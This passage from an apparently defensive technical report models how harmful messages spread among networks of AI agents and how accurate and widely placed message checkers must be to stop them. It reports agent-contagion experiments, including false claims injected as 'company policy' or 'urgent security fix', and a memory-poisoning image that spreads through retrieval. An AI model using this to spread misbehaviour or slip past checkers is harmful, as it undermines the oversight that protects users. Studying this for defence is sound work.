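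Spread also depends on what agents are doing and what they believe. In the chains, agents with a coding task spread the message less than idle ones, mainly because an affected agent worked on its project files and didn't pass the message on. Telling agents that they were on a social network also reduced the spread substantially, because they trusted the other agent less. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that adoption depended on how plausible a claim was, how reliable its source seemed, and the agent's assigned persona and prior beliefs. Changing only the prior belief could make an agent readily accept what others told it, or never accept it.

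These factors all affect p, but R0 also depends on who reads what. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated 30 people's AI assistants and found that each agent affected early on affected 1.3 to 2.1 others, depending on the model. In smaller simulations from the same paper, DeepSeek V4 Pro always adopted the misbehaviour on reading it, and Kimi K2.6 did so about three times in four. Yet in the 30-person simulations, R was 1.6 for DeepSeek and 2.1 for Kimi. Kimi's figure was higher because one of its assistants, whose documents had the most readers in that run, affected 19 others. The required catch rates would be 37% for DeepSeek and 53% for Kimi, although the adoption rates alone would suggest that DeepSeek needs the higher one.

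The table below shows how much the number of contacts matters for some of the transmission probabilities above. The rows for inherited work treat adoption as if it were transmission.

| Measured rate | 2 contacts | 5 contacts | 10 contacts | 50 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (chain, other files) | none | none | 41% | 88% |
| 40% (inherited work, GLM-5.3 Flash) | none | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 55% (chain, core file) | 9% | 64% | 82% | 96% |
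| 95% (inherited work, Qwen3.8-27B) | 47% | 79% | 89% | 98% |

An agent with a transmission probability of 17% needs no checker in a team of six, if the threshold is the only criterion. On a message board with 50 readers, the same agent needs a better checker than an agent with a transmission probability of 55% and ten contacts. R0 is therefore a property of the deployment rather than of the model alone.

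Multiplying p by the number of contacts assumes that an extra reader doesn't make the sender less persuasive to the others. This is reasonable for a message board, where a post takes the same effort to write whether ten agents read it or fifty, but less so for agents that talk one to one and have a limited number of turns. Niu and colleagues show that if each sender divides a fixed amount of communication among its contacts, R0 doesn't depend on the number of contacts.

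A developer with a particular system may find p easier to estimate than the number of contacts. If 55 out of 100 test conversations ended in transmission, the 95% confidence interval for p would run from about 45% to 65%. With ten contacts per affected agent, the required catch rate would then be between 78% and 85%. If the developer had miscounted and affected agents really had twenty contacts, the required catch rate would be 91% at p = 55%.

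## How does the shape of the network change the accuracy required?

Two networks with the same average number of contacts per agent can need very different checker accuracy if the contacts are distributed differently. An agent with 60 contacts can pick up misbehaviour from any of them, so it is likely to be affected much sooner than an agent with four, and it can then pass the misbehaviour to far more agents. With the same checker on every link, the required catch rate is still 1 − 1/R0, but R0 also depends on how unevenly the contacts are distributed.

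### Why spread reaches the best-connected agents

Suppose every link runs both ways, and let k be an agent's degree, the number of links it has. If we follow a random link to one of its ends, the chance of arriving at a given agent is proportional to k, so we are fifteen times as likely to reach a given agent with 60 links as a given agent with four. Misbehaviour travels along links, so the agents it reaches have more contacts than average.

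An agent that has just become affected has k − 1 contacts left to affect, because one of its links leads back to the agent that affected it. Averaging k − 1 over the agents that spread reaches, each weighted by its degree, gives ⟨k(k − 1)⟩/⟨k⟩, where angle brackets mean an average over all agents. Each of these contacts becomes affected if the checker misses the message and the reader adopts it, so

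R = (1 − s) × p × ⟨k(k − 1)⟩/⟨k⟩.

The last factor also equals the mean number of contacts per agent, minus one, plus the variance of that number divided by its mean. A developer therefore needs only the mean and variance, as long as the links are otherwise random and affected agents don't recover and catch the misbehaviour again.

Suppose p = 0.2 and the mean degree is 6.8. In a random graph, where every pair of agents has the same small chance of a link, degrees follow a Poisson distribution and the last factor is 6.8. R0 is then 1.36 and the required catch rate is 26%. If instead 95% of agents have degree 4 and 5% are hubs with degree 60, the mean is still 6.8, but the last factor is 27.7, so R0 is about 5.5 and the required catch rate is 82%.

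The hubs hold 44% of all link ends in the second network, so they make up nearly half of the agents reached early on. On average, an affected hub passes the misbehaviour to about 12 more agents. An affected ordinary agent passes it to an average of 0.6, so the misbehaviour would die out if it reached only ordinary agents.

A developer who plants harmful messages with random agents and counts only the agents directly affected might miss this difference. A randomly chosen seed directly affects 1.36 agents on average in both networks, because it is no more likely than any other agent to be a hub. The second hop adds about 1.8 agents in the random graph and 7.5 in the hub network, so the direct count would badly underestimate R0 in the hub network.

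The next table gives calculated take-off chances for a random seed in very large versions of the two networks.

| Catch rate | R, random graph | Seeds that take off | R, hub network | Seeds that take off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.36 | 48% | 5.5 | 44% |
| 25% | 1.02 | 4% | 4.2 | 34% |
| 50% | 0.68 | none | 2.8 | 22% |
| 75% | 0.34 | none | 1.4 | 7% |
| 85% | 0.20 | none | 0.8 | none |

Without a checker, the hub network is slightly safer than the random graph. Most of its agents have only four contacts, so many seeds never reach a hub, and many ordinary agents escape even a large outbreak. But a checker that catches half of all harmful messages stops large outbreaks in the random graph, while in the hub network it only halves the share of seeds that cause them. We therefore can't reliably predict how accurate a checker has to be from how bad outbreaks are without one.

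### Agents that both read and write a lot

Many links between agents run one way. Let k_in be the number of agents that an agent reads and k_out the number that read it. An agent's chance of becoming affected is proportional to k_in, and the number of agents it then exposes is k_out, so

R = (1 − s) × p × ⟨k_in k_out⟩/⟨k⟩,

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of readers, which is also the average number of agents read. There is no "minus one" here, because an agent's readers needn't include the agent that affected it.

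The agents that raise R most are those that both read many others and have many readers. An agent with a thousand readers that reads nobody is dangerous if misbehaviour starts with it, but it can't pick up misbehaviour from other agents. An agent that reads a thousand others and has no readers will often become affected but can't pass anything on. The calculated figures in the table show how much this matters when 5% of agents have 60 readers, the rest have four, and p is again 0.2.

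| How much the agents with 60 readers read | R0 | Required catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 other agents each, while the rest read four | 5.7 | 83% |
| As much as everyone else, on average | 1.36 | 26% |
| Four other agents each, while a different 5% read 60 | 1.13 | 11% |

The number of links and the number of readers per agent are the same in every row, so a developer who knows only how many readers each agent has can't tell whether a mediocre checker would be accurate enough.

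### What the Moltbook network looks like

The best data on a large agent network come from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. Researchers can't see who reads what there, so they treat a comment on a post as evidence that the commenter read it. In their diagrams, they usually draw the arrow from commenter to author, although the post's text travels the other way.

All the measurements show a very uneven network. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) covers 39,924 accounts. An account had comments from 14.4 others on average, but the median was 6 and the maximum 1,031. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) found that the top 10% of accounts received nearly half of all incoming links. The average number of links varies with the period and with what counts as a link.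 *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) puts it at 4.2.

R depends most on whether the accounts that read a lot also write a lot, and mostly they seem not to. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) studied comments on posts during the site's first twelve days. It ranked accounts by how much attention they attracted and, separately, by how actively they commented on others' posts, and the two top-twenty lists had no account in common. Only 27% of accounts both posted and commented, and only about 1% of links ran in both directions. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) put the share of two-way links at about 20%, but it also counted replies to comments and covered only the first three and a half days.

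There were exceptions, and a single one can be enough to change R. The account eudaemon_0 received comments from 423 agents and commented on posts by 401. This one account out of 14,067 adds about 1.6 to ⟨k_in k_out⟩/⟨k⟩, or 0.3 to R0 at p = 0.2, calculated from the counts that Price and colleagues give. Another account, Senator_Tommy, received comments from 288 agents but commented on posts by only 12, so it adds about a fiftieth as much.

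These figures assume that text travels only from a post to its commenters. If authors also read the comments under their posts, each link runs both ways, and the most active commenter becomes a hub that can pass text to the 3,473 agents whose posts it had commented on. In the two-way formula, this account alone would raise R0 to at least 11 at p = 0.2, which would require a catch rate of 91%.

That 91% needs careful interpretation, because an average dominated by one account describes a single burst better than steady growth. An affected commenter would affect about 700 agents at the next hop, roughly 5% of the network. If the commenter couldn't then become affected again, further spread would depend on the rest of the network, which might be below the threshold. A developer should therefore calculate R both with and without the largest hubs. If R is above 1 only when the hubs are included,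 the main danger is a rare burst of known size.

Moltbook also departs from the random linking that the formula assumes. Hou and Ji found that highly connected agents linked to agents with few connections more often than chance would produce. This usually lowers R. In the example with hubs of degree 60, if hubs never linked to one another, the calculated R0 would fall from 5.5 to 2.4 and the required catch rate from 82% to 59%.

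Comments probably understate reading, since an agent can read a post without commenting on it. Price and colleagues could also retrieve at most 100 comments per post, so their counts for popular accounts are too low. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that activity promoted by seven accounts on Moltbook faded soon after those accounts stopped. The separation between heavy readers and heavily read accounts may still help explain this, because the accounts with the largest audiences may have read too little to pick up the activity.

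### Networks with no threshold

Researchers often describe uneven networks with a power law, in which the share of agents with degree k is proportional to k^(−γ). These networks are called scale-free, and they have more very large hubs when γ is smaller. If γ is 3 or less, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network grows, and R grows with it. A large enough network is then above the threshold, however small p is.

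Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001) made this result well known in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, where they tried to explain how computer viruses could survive for so long while infecting so few computers. Records of 814 viruses showed that many strains survived for months or more than a year, although anti-virus software was usually available within days or weeks of the first report. Yet each strain infected only a tiny fraction of computers. The standard theory could explain this only if nearly every successful virus happened to be just above the threshold.

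Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani instead simulated viruses on scale-free networks of up to 8.5 million machines, with γ = 3 and an average of six links. Cleaned machines could catch the virus again, as in the earlier IBM models. They found no threshold. A virus with any positive spreading rate could persist if the network was large enough, but a slowly spreading virus infected very few machines at a time.

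If there is no threshold, no imperfect catch rate could guarantee that a misbehaviour dies out in an arbitrarily large network, but an imperfect checker could still be very useful. By their formula for the infected share, if each affected agent transmits along each link at a tenth of the rate at which it recovers, about 7% of agents would be affected at any time. A checker that caught half of the harmful messages would reduce this to about 0.3%.

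Real networks have a largest hub, so they do have a threshold, though it can be very low. In *Immunization of complex networks*, the largest degree in a scale-free network with γ = 3 grows roughly as the square root of the number of agents. The table shows the required catch rate calculated from this relation for p = 0.1 and an average of six contacts, assuming each agent is affected at most once. A random graph with the same average would have R0 = 0.6 and need no checker.

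| Number of agents | R0 | Required catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 | 22% |
| 1 million | 2.0 | 49% |
| 1 billion | 3.0 | 67% |

A checker that was accurate enough for a small network could thus become inadequate as the network grew, even if the average number of contacts stayed the same. The increase is slow at γ = 3 and faster for smaller exponents. According to the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), treating all degrees as equal can overestimate the threshold by a factor of ten or more.

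Sodano and colleagues estimated an exponent of about 1.5 for the number of commenters on Moltbook, but this does not establish that the threshold vanishes there. The power law fitted poorly among the most popular accounts, which matter most for R, and the exponent describes only one direction of the links. Calculating ⟨k_in k_out⟩ from the actual list of links would be much more reliable than extrapolating from a fitted curve.

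### Whether agents can catch it again

The threshold vanishes for γ ≤ 3 whether or not agents can become affected more than once. In networks with fewer large hubs (γ > 3), whether it vanishes depends on whether agents can be affected again after they recover.

Suppose a hub has k contacts. Let λ be the rate at which an affected agent transmits along each link, relative to its rate of recovery. While the hub is affected, it affects roughly λk contacts when λ is small. If the hub then recovers, each of those contacts has roughly a λ chance of affecting it again. The hub and its contacts can therefore keep the misbehaviour going by themselves if λ × λk is above 1, or equivalently if λ is above 1/√k. For a hub with 10,000 contacts, a λ just above 0.01 is enough.

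Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, show that this mechanism removes the threshold in any fixed network whose largest hub keeps growing with the network, even if γ is well above 3. Chatterjee and Durrett (2009), in *Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions*, had already proved this for power-law networks with γ above 3, showing that an infection with any positive transmission rate very likely lasts for a time that grows almost exponentially with network size.

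If recovery is lasting, the hub can become affected only once, so it can't keep the misbehaviour going in this way. The threshold then stays above zero when γ is above 3.

| Network | Threshold with lasting recovery | Threshold with reinfection |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, γ between 2 and 3 | falls to zero as the network grows | falls to zero as the network grows |
| Power law, γ above 3 | stays above zero | falls to zero if the links are fixed |
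| Every agent's degree below a fixed limit | stays above zero | stays above zero |

When agents can be reinfected, the standard approximation puts the threshold at λ = 1 divided by the spectral radius of the matrix that records who can influence whom. The spectral radius is the matrix's largest eigenvalue in absolute value. If we start with one affected agent and multiply by the matrix repeatedly, the number of exposures eventually grows by this factor at each hop. The spectral radius is k when every agent has k two-way links, and √k for a single hub with k contacts that have no other links. *Epidemic thresholds of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible model on networks* (Ferreira, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2012) found in large simulations with reinfection that this approximation was generally more accurate than a formula based only on how many links each agent has, though it was often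 off by a constant factor.

With lasting recovery, the spectral radius can make a system look much more dangerous than it is. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras tested this on networks of three sizes with γ = 4.5. The spectral radius gave a threshold between about 0.06 and 0.11, depending on size, while the degree-based formula gave 0.31 for all three. The simulations agreed much better with 0.31. At λ = 0.3, a developer relying on the spectral radius could conclude that the largest network needed a catch rate of about 81%, although it needed no checker.

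Agents can fit either case. An agent whose session is reset with no memory of the incident can catch the same misbehaviour again. An agent that shuts down permanently can't, and one that keeps a reliable warning in its memory probably won't. A system that routinely resets misbehaving agents and returns them to the same network is therefore closer to the reinfection case, and its largest hub deserves particular attention.

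The mechanism also works only if the hub keeps the same contacts long enough to catch the misbehaviour back from them. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras note that contacts between people usually change too quickly for this, which limits the result's relevance to disease. Contacts may also change too quickly on Moltbook, where *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found no stable central accounts in the daily networks. A supervisor agent that exchanges messages with the same thousand workers for weeks would fit the theory much better.

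Even in very large networks, the threshold can depend on more than how many links each node has. *Finite epidemic thresholds in fractal scale-free 'large-world' networks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2008) describes a family of scale-free networks that keep a threshold because of how their links are arranged.

### Hubs and workers in small teams

Most teams of agents that developers build are small and have a deliberately chosen shape. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested how errors spread in such teams, including stars, where workers communicate only through a supervisor, and meshes, where every agent reads every other agent. To measure spread cleanly, they gave teams of five agents a meaningless random codeword and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds. They then fitted β, the chance that an affected agent affects a given reader in one round, and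 δ, the chance that an affected agent stops repeating the codeword.

| Team | β | δ | Spectral radius | β × spectral radius | Final share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |
| Layered | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |

The spectral radii and the products are calculated from the team layouts. In this model, an error grows at first if β times the spectral radius exceeds δ. The condition fits the star and the mesh but not the layered team, a one-way chain in which the codeword travelled from each agent to the next. Xie and colleagues call the condition a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

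The transmission chance per link, β, was much lower in the mesh than in the star. Using the star's β to predict spread in the mesh would have overestimated early growth by about 80%. One possible reason is that an agent reading four messages in a round gives each less attention. The difference suggests that developers should measure transmission in the layout they plan to use.

Because δ was close to zero, the condition requires almost perfect checkers. The calculated minimum catch rate is about 98% for the mesh, and no imperfect checker would be enough for the star. These thresholds are misleading for short jobs. If agents never recover, even very slow spread eventually reaches all of them, but these teams ran for only five rounds. With a checker that catches 90% of harmful messages, the fitted mesh model predicts fewer than one additional affected agent on average by the end. The length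 of the job therefore matters more than the threshold for a team that finishes quickly.

Where the error starts can matter even more. Xie and colleagues planted a false notice about a data source in four-agent star teams built with two software frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI. The infection rate was 100% in both when they gave the notice to the supervisor, but 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when they gave it to a worker. One agent in a team of four is 25%, so either the rate excludes the worker that received the notice or that worker often failed to repeat it.

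Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to the shape of the network, since an error that starts with a worker has to pass through the supervisor to reach anyone else. Shape probably doesn't explain all of it. In their linear model, the calculated early effect of an error planted in the supervisor of a four-agent star is about 1.7 times that of one planted in a worker, but the measured ratios were 10.3 and 6.3. Workers probably follow a supervisor's messages more readily than a supervisor repeats a worker's claims, so p would differ between the two directions of the same link.

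The catch rate required then differs greatly between messages sent by the supervisor and messages sent by workers, which a single rate for the whole team hides. If three workers always adopt what their supervisor sends, a checker would have to catch about 97% of harmful messages to keep the chance that a compromised supervisor affects any of them below 10%. A much less accurate checker could be enough for messages from workers to the supervisor.

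In another of their experiments, attackers inserted a false claim into a message and presented it as company policy or as an urgent security fix. The attack succeeded in 98% to 100% of runs in LangGraph's star but in only 32% to 52% in CrewAI's, depending on the task and the presentation. In the two mesh frameworks, it succeeded in at least 95% of runs. The two stars therefore differed from each other far more than LangGraph's star differed from the meshes.

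### When the shape stops mattering

The formulas above don't apply if each sender divides a fixed amount of communication equally among its readers. Niu and colleagues prove that the threshold is then the same for every network in which every agent has at least one reader. If b is the total exposure that an affected agent can produce and q is the chance that a reader adopts what it receives, then

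R0 = q × b,

however many hubs the network has.

This is because a hub with 60 readers then produces no more total exposure than an agent with four, and only divides it across more readers. Spread still reaches hubs more often than other agents, but reaching one no longer speeds it up. If every agent in the earlier example could produce enough exposure to affect 1.36 others, the hub network would need a catch rate of 26% instead of 82%, the same as the random graph.

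The theorem requires all agents to be equally likely to adopt what they receive. If hubs are more likely to do so than other agents, the network's shape matters again. The theorem also covers only the threshold, not the size of outbreaks. In simulations by Niu and colleagues with 32 agents and R fixed at 1.2, the share of runs with an outbreak still ranged from 16% to 28%, depending on how many links each agent had.

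The same mathematics applies to limits on reading. If every agent takes in the same total amount of material, divided among the agents it reads, and is equally likely to adopt any of it, then R0 again doesn't depend on the shape of the network. In this case, an account with a million readers doesn't change the threshold, because its readers give less attention to other material. A seed that starts at such an account is still very dangerous, because it can reach so many readers directly.

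Which case applies depends mostly on how messages travel. Hubs have their full effect when agents use a message board, share a folder, or have a supervisor that copies one instruction to all its workers, provided that readers take in everything they receive. The situation is closer to the fixed-budget case when agents talk one to one, or when a supervisor writes a separate message for each worker and can send only a limited number.

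Many real systems probably lie between the two. An agent on a busy forum may read only the top twenty posts in its feed each time it runs, but agents that run more often read more and usually write more too. This correlation between reading and writing raises R, as ⟨k_in k_out⟩ describes.

This distinction also affects which limits are worth imposing. Capping the number of messages an agent can send does little if a single message can reach everyone. Capping total deliveries, so that a message to 60 readers counts as 60, brings the system closer to the fixed budget. This could considerably reduce the required catch rate without changing the checker, but it would also slow down every agent that has a good reason to write to many others.

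## What if only some agents are checked?

The catch rates calculated so far assume that a checker inspects every message. Many systems will fall short of that. Some agents may belong to another company, and some messages may travel by routes that nobody planned, as on the July message board. Suppose that a share c of agents, scattered at random, have a checker on their incoming messages. A harmful message then meets a checker with probability c, and the checker stops it with probability s, so

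R = R0 × (1 − cs).

R falls to 1 when the coverage is

c = (1 − 1/R0)/s.

This is the standard result for an imperfect vaccine. *Statistical physics of vaccination* (Wang, Bauch and colleagues, 2016) cites failure rates of 2% to 50% for licensed vaccines in clinical trials. By the formula, a vaccine that fails half the time can't stop a disease with an R0 above 2, even if everyone takes it.

The table shows the calculated catch rate that a checker needs at different levels of coverage.

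| R0 | 100% coverage | 90% coverage | 80% coverage | 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 37% | 42% | 48% |
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 63% | 71% |
| 4 | 75% | 83% | 94% | impossible |
| 10 | 90% | 100% | impossible | impossible |

At R0 = 4 and 70% coverage, even a perfect checker isn't enough, because each affected agent would still affect an average of 1.2 unchecked agents, which is enough to sustain the spread among the unchecked 30%. The developer would have to extend the coverage or lower R0. At R0 = 3, for example, a checker that is just over 95% effective would be enough.

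Checking covered agents twice lowers the accuracy they need but not the minimum coverage. If a second checker inspects what each covered agent sends, and its misses are independent of the first checker's, then

R = R0 × [(1 − c) + c(1 − s)²].

With R0 = 4 and 80% coverage, the required catch rate drops from 94% to 75%. With 70% coverage, R still can't fall below 1.2.

### Gaps that cluster

Unchecked agents are often not scattered at random. If one team hasn't installed the checker, its agents probably talk mostly to one another.

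Suppose R0 is 4, the checker catches 95% of harmful messages, and 20% of agents have no checker. If contacts are random, R is 0.96. If the unchecked agents talk only to each other, R among them is still 4.

Hiraoka, Rizi and colleagues (2021), in *Herd Immunity and Epidemic Size in Networks with Vaccination Homophily*, worked out what happens between these extremes. Homophily is the tendency of like to connect with like. They measure it with an index h, which is 0 when contacts are random and 1 when protected and unprotected people never meet. For agents, the share of an unchecked agent's contacts that are also unchecked is (1 − c) + ch, and the required coverage becomes

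c = (1 − 1/R0) × [1 − (1 − s)R0h] / [s(1 − h)].

The following figures, calculated from their model, use R0 = 4 and s = 0.95. The second and third columns assume 80% coverage.

| h | Unchecked agent's contacts that are also unchecked | R | Required coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.96 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 1.22 | 86% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 1.50 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 1.65 | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 4.00 | 100% |

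At 80% coverage, an h of 0.016 is enough to push R above 1. This h raises the share of unchecked contacts from 20% to about 21%, a change that a developer would be unlikely to notice. A system that would be barely below the threshold under random mixing may therefore be above it.

Once h reaches 1/R0, which is 0.25 in this example, only full coverage works. However few agents are unchecked, at least a quarter of each one's contacts are then with other unchecked agents, so each affected agent in this group affects at least one more. Keeping the group small still limits the damage, because the outbreak soon runs out of unchecked agents.

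An outbreak can be largest at intermediate levels of clustering. Hiraoka and colleagues give an example with R0 = 3, 80% coverage and a vaccine that blocks 75% of infections. The outbreak reaches 13% of the population when contacts are random, peaks at 24% when h is about 0.62, and by calculation falls to about 19% when the two groups are completely separate. At intermediate levels, the unprotected group has a large outbreak and still has enough links to the protected group to infect many of its members.

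*Vaccination with partial transmission and social distancing on contact networks* (Hurry, Mozeika and Annibale, 2021) studies protection that acts on what an infected person passes on, like a checker on an agent's outgoing messages. In its model, vaccinated people still catch the disease but recover sooner. The coverage formula stays the same if s is the proportion by which vaccination reduces transmission. In one example, vaccinated people recover five times as fast, which works out to only a two-thirds reduction in transmission across each link. R0 is 1.5, so with random contacts half the population would need the vaccine. As the share of links between vaccinated and unvaccinated people rose, both the risk of an epidemic and the required coverage fell, because vaccinated people blocked more of the routes between unvaccinated ones.

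Hurry and colleagues also compared ways of cutting links in a random graph where 65% of people recovered quickly. Cutting links to slow-recovering people reduced the risk more than cutting links between people with many contacts, because many of those links joined people who rarely transmitted. This suggests restricting what unchecked agents can send before restricting busy agents that already have good checkers. The result may not hold in a network with large hubs, because the number of contacts per person varies much less in a random graph.

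Networks with the same value of h can also differ in where the clustering occurs. *Homophily Within and Across Groups* (Rizi, Michielan and colleagues, 2025) built networks out of separate pairs and fully connected groups of four, and moved the clustering between the two while holding h at 0.5. In one case, protection cut transmission between the protected and the unprotected to a tenth but did not reduce it among the protected, much like a checker that inspects only messages between two teams. The transmission probability at which large outbreaks became possible then ranged from 0.5 to 0.64, depending on where the clustering was.

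More clustering made spread easier in that case, but harder when protection worked only between two protected people. Clustering would likewise help a checker that works only if both sender and reader have installed it, because the checker would cover more of the links. Developers therefore need to know which messages a checker covers as well as how many agents have one.

### Checking the hubs

Random coverage is wasteful if a few agents do most of the spreading. In the hub network from the previous section, where 95% of agents have four contacts, 5% have 60 and p is 0.2, R0 is 5.5. If only the hubs have checkers, and these inspect only incoming messages, then

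R = 0.2 × [0.95 × 4 × 3 + 0.05 × 60 × 59 × (1 − s)] / 6.8.

This falls to 1 at a catch rate of 87%. If placed at random, the same checker would have to cover 94% of agents instead of 5%. If independent checkers inspect hubs' incoming and outgoing messages, each needs to catch only 64%. The two checks might not be independent if a hub forwards text unchanged.

Checking every agent except the hubs would be almost useless. Even if perfect checkers screened every message sent to ordinary agents, R would still be 5.2, because hubs in this network also link to one another. A developer also has to find nearly all of the hubs, because the share of hubs with a checker, multiplied by the catch rate, must be at least 0.87. Even a perfect checker fails if the developer misses more than 13% of the hubs.

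Checking only the hubs cuts running costs by less than it cuts the number of agents covered. The hubs are 5% of agents but receive 44% of messages if all links are equally busy. If the messages they send are checked too, the number of checks rises to 88% of the number of messages. A false alarm at a hub may also hold up many other agents.

Anti-virus software is an example of protection without targeting. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* attributes the long survival of computer viruses partly to users deciding for themselves whether to scan files and install updates, which made protection close to random. Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham write in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* that random protection would have to cover almost 100% of computers to stop viruses on the Internet.

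### When the hubs are unknown

A developer who has complete message logs can count each agent's contacts. This is harder when other organisations run some of the agents. Cohen and colleagues proposed acquaintance immunisation, which needs no map of the network. It picks a person at random, then protects one of that person's contacts, also chosen at random. This tends to find hubs because they are contacts of many people, which is also why spread tends to reach them.

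The table shows the calculated share of agents in the hub network that would need a perfect checker on incoming messages.

| How the developer chooses agents | Share of agents covered |
|---|---|
| At random | 82% |
| A random contact of a random agent | 16% |
| Only hubs | 4.4% |

Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues (2007) write in *Improving immunization strategies* that the acquaintance method usually has to cover 20% to 25% of the population. They describe a variant that still uses only local information but does about as well as the best methods that need a map of the whole network. In the hub network, a simple improvement would be to count each chosen agent's contacts and skip agents with only four.

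The method needs more care when messages travel one way. Choosing an agent that a random agent reads tends to find agents with many readers, but these may read little themselves. Choosing one of a random agent's readers tends to find agents that read a lot, but these may write little. Checkers help most on agents that both read and write a lot, and neither choice reliably finds them.

According to the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, a random walk along the links works as well as the acquaintance method, because it also visits nodes in proportion to their number of contacts. When some links are stronger than others, choosing the contacts with the strongest links works better than choosing contacts at random. For agents, that could mean checking the contacts that each sampled agent exchanges the most messages with.

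### Choosing agents by the spectral radius

Choosing which agents to check by their number of contacts can also select the wrong ones. Suppose a system contains a hub with 60 contacts that have no other links and, separately, a team of 12 agents who all read one another, so each has only 11 contacts. The spectral radius, or early growth factor, is √60, or about 7.7, for the hub and its contacts, and 11 for the team. Removing the hub leaves the spectral radius of the whole system at 11, while removing one team member lowers it to 10.

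Avena, Gaudillière and colleagues (2026), in *Network node immunization*, look for the set of nodes whose removal lowers the largest eigenvalue the most. Trying every set is impossible even for fairly small networks, since there are about 10²³ ways to choose 10 agents out of 1,000. An established method called Netshield instead builds the set one node at a time, using the score

2λ × Σ u(x)² − Σ a(x,y) u(x) u(y).

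Here λ is the largest eigenvalue, u(x) is node x's entry in the matching eigenvector, and a(x,y) is the strength of the link between x and y. The first sum, over the chosen nodes, favours those that are central to the spread. The second, over pairs of chosen nodes, penalises choosing neighbours, because the effects of removing them partly overlap. Avena and colleagues add a randomised search that can find sets Netshield misses, using a similar amount of computation.

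Removing a node corresponds to placing a perfect checker on everything an agent reads and writes. For an imperfect checker on incoming messages, a developer could multiply the strength of those links by 1 − s and recalculate the spectral radius. This approach suits systems where agents can be affected again after a reset. If recovery lasts, the spectral radius may be a poor guide to where to put checkers.

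### Placement in teams of AI agents

Itkin (2026), in *How Much Does Correctness Cost?*, tested hub placement with 25 agents running Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Six agents always asserted a falsehood, and the free agents copied the majority of their neighbours. Itkin then added correctors, which always asserted the truth. Giving the truth an even chance of winning took about 1.7 correctors at the best-connected positions, or about 7 at random positions. When the correctors were a larger model that had to work out the answers and was right 89% of the time, the numbers rose to 3.8 and 10.

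The advantage of hub placement disappeared when the free agents had full evidence of their own, because they no longer needed to copy their neighbours. In Itkin's model, a corrector that sometimes errs can also spread its errors to the whole group if it sits on a dominant hub. And if the false agents cluster in one community, that community needs enough correctors of its own, however many there are elsewhere. Correctors argue for the truth rather than blocking messages, so these numbers don't convert into catch rates. They still support checking hubs when agents rely heavily on one another.

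Xie and colleagues tested something closer to a checker in the small teams described earlier. Their program sits between agents and splits each message into separate claims. It compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed, lets through those that follow from the record and sends back those that contradict it. Claims that do neither are uncertain, and the program can handle them under three policies:

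- The light policy forwards them with a warning tag.
- The hub-focused policy looks for outside evidence on claims from agents that combine, summarise or decide, and treats the rest like the light policy.
- The strict policy looks for outside evidence on every uncertain claim.

All three policies screen every message and differ only in where they apply the expensive check. The table averages results over three kinds of team and three ways of presenting a false claim. For comparison, it includes teams whose agents only reviewed their own output. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process.

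| Policy | Final result free of the false claim | Result also usable | Tokens per usable, clean result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review only | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 s |
| Light | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 s |
| Hub-focused | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 s |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 s |

On average, the strict policy gained five percentage points over the light policy, while the hub-focused policy gained four with about a quarter as many extra tokens. But results differed greatly between teams. The next table shows the results when the attacker presented the false claim as company policy, with the tokens per usable, clean result in brackets.

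| Team | Light | Hub-focused | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain (MetaGPT) | 85% (16,000) | 88% (23,200) | 95% (49,600) |
| Mesh (AutoGen) | 97% (30,000) | 95% (30,100) | 100% (77,800) |
| Star (LangGraph) | 58% (14,400) | 86% (38,300) | 85% (37,900) |

Checking the hub helped most in the star, where it prevented about two thirds of the failures that remained under the light policy. It also cost as much as checking everything, probably because most of the uncertain claims came from the hub. In the mesh, the hub-focused policy cost almost the same as the light one and did no better, which makes sense if few agents there counted as hubs. Targeted checking therefore makes the most sense in networks that have real hubs but also a lot of other traffic. These teams were too small to show how much a developer could save in such a network.

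When the attacker presented the claim as an urgent security fix, the star's result stayed clean in 77% of runs under all three policies. Checking more claims did not help, so the evidence check was probably failing on the claims that mattered.

### Protecting a few agents and spreading a cure

According to the coverage formula, checking a random 3% of agents can stop misbehaviour only if its R0 is no higher than about 1.03. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this limit in *Cowpox* by making the protection itself spread. They simulated 128 agents that chatted in random pairs about images from their albums. An attacker planted an image designed so that an agent's memory search would pick it ahead of others. An agent that retrieved the image behaved harmfully and passed it on.

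Only four agents had protection. Each used a language model to check its own answers for signs of infection, and when it found any, it made a cure, which was a harmless image that ranked even higher in the memory search than the harmful one. Other agents then retrieved the cure instead and passed it on in the same way. In theory, the infection dies out if the cure converts infected agents faster than the harmful image converts cured ones.

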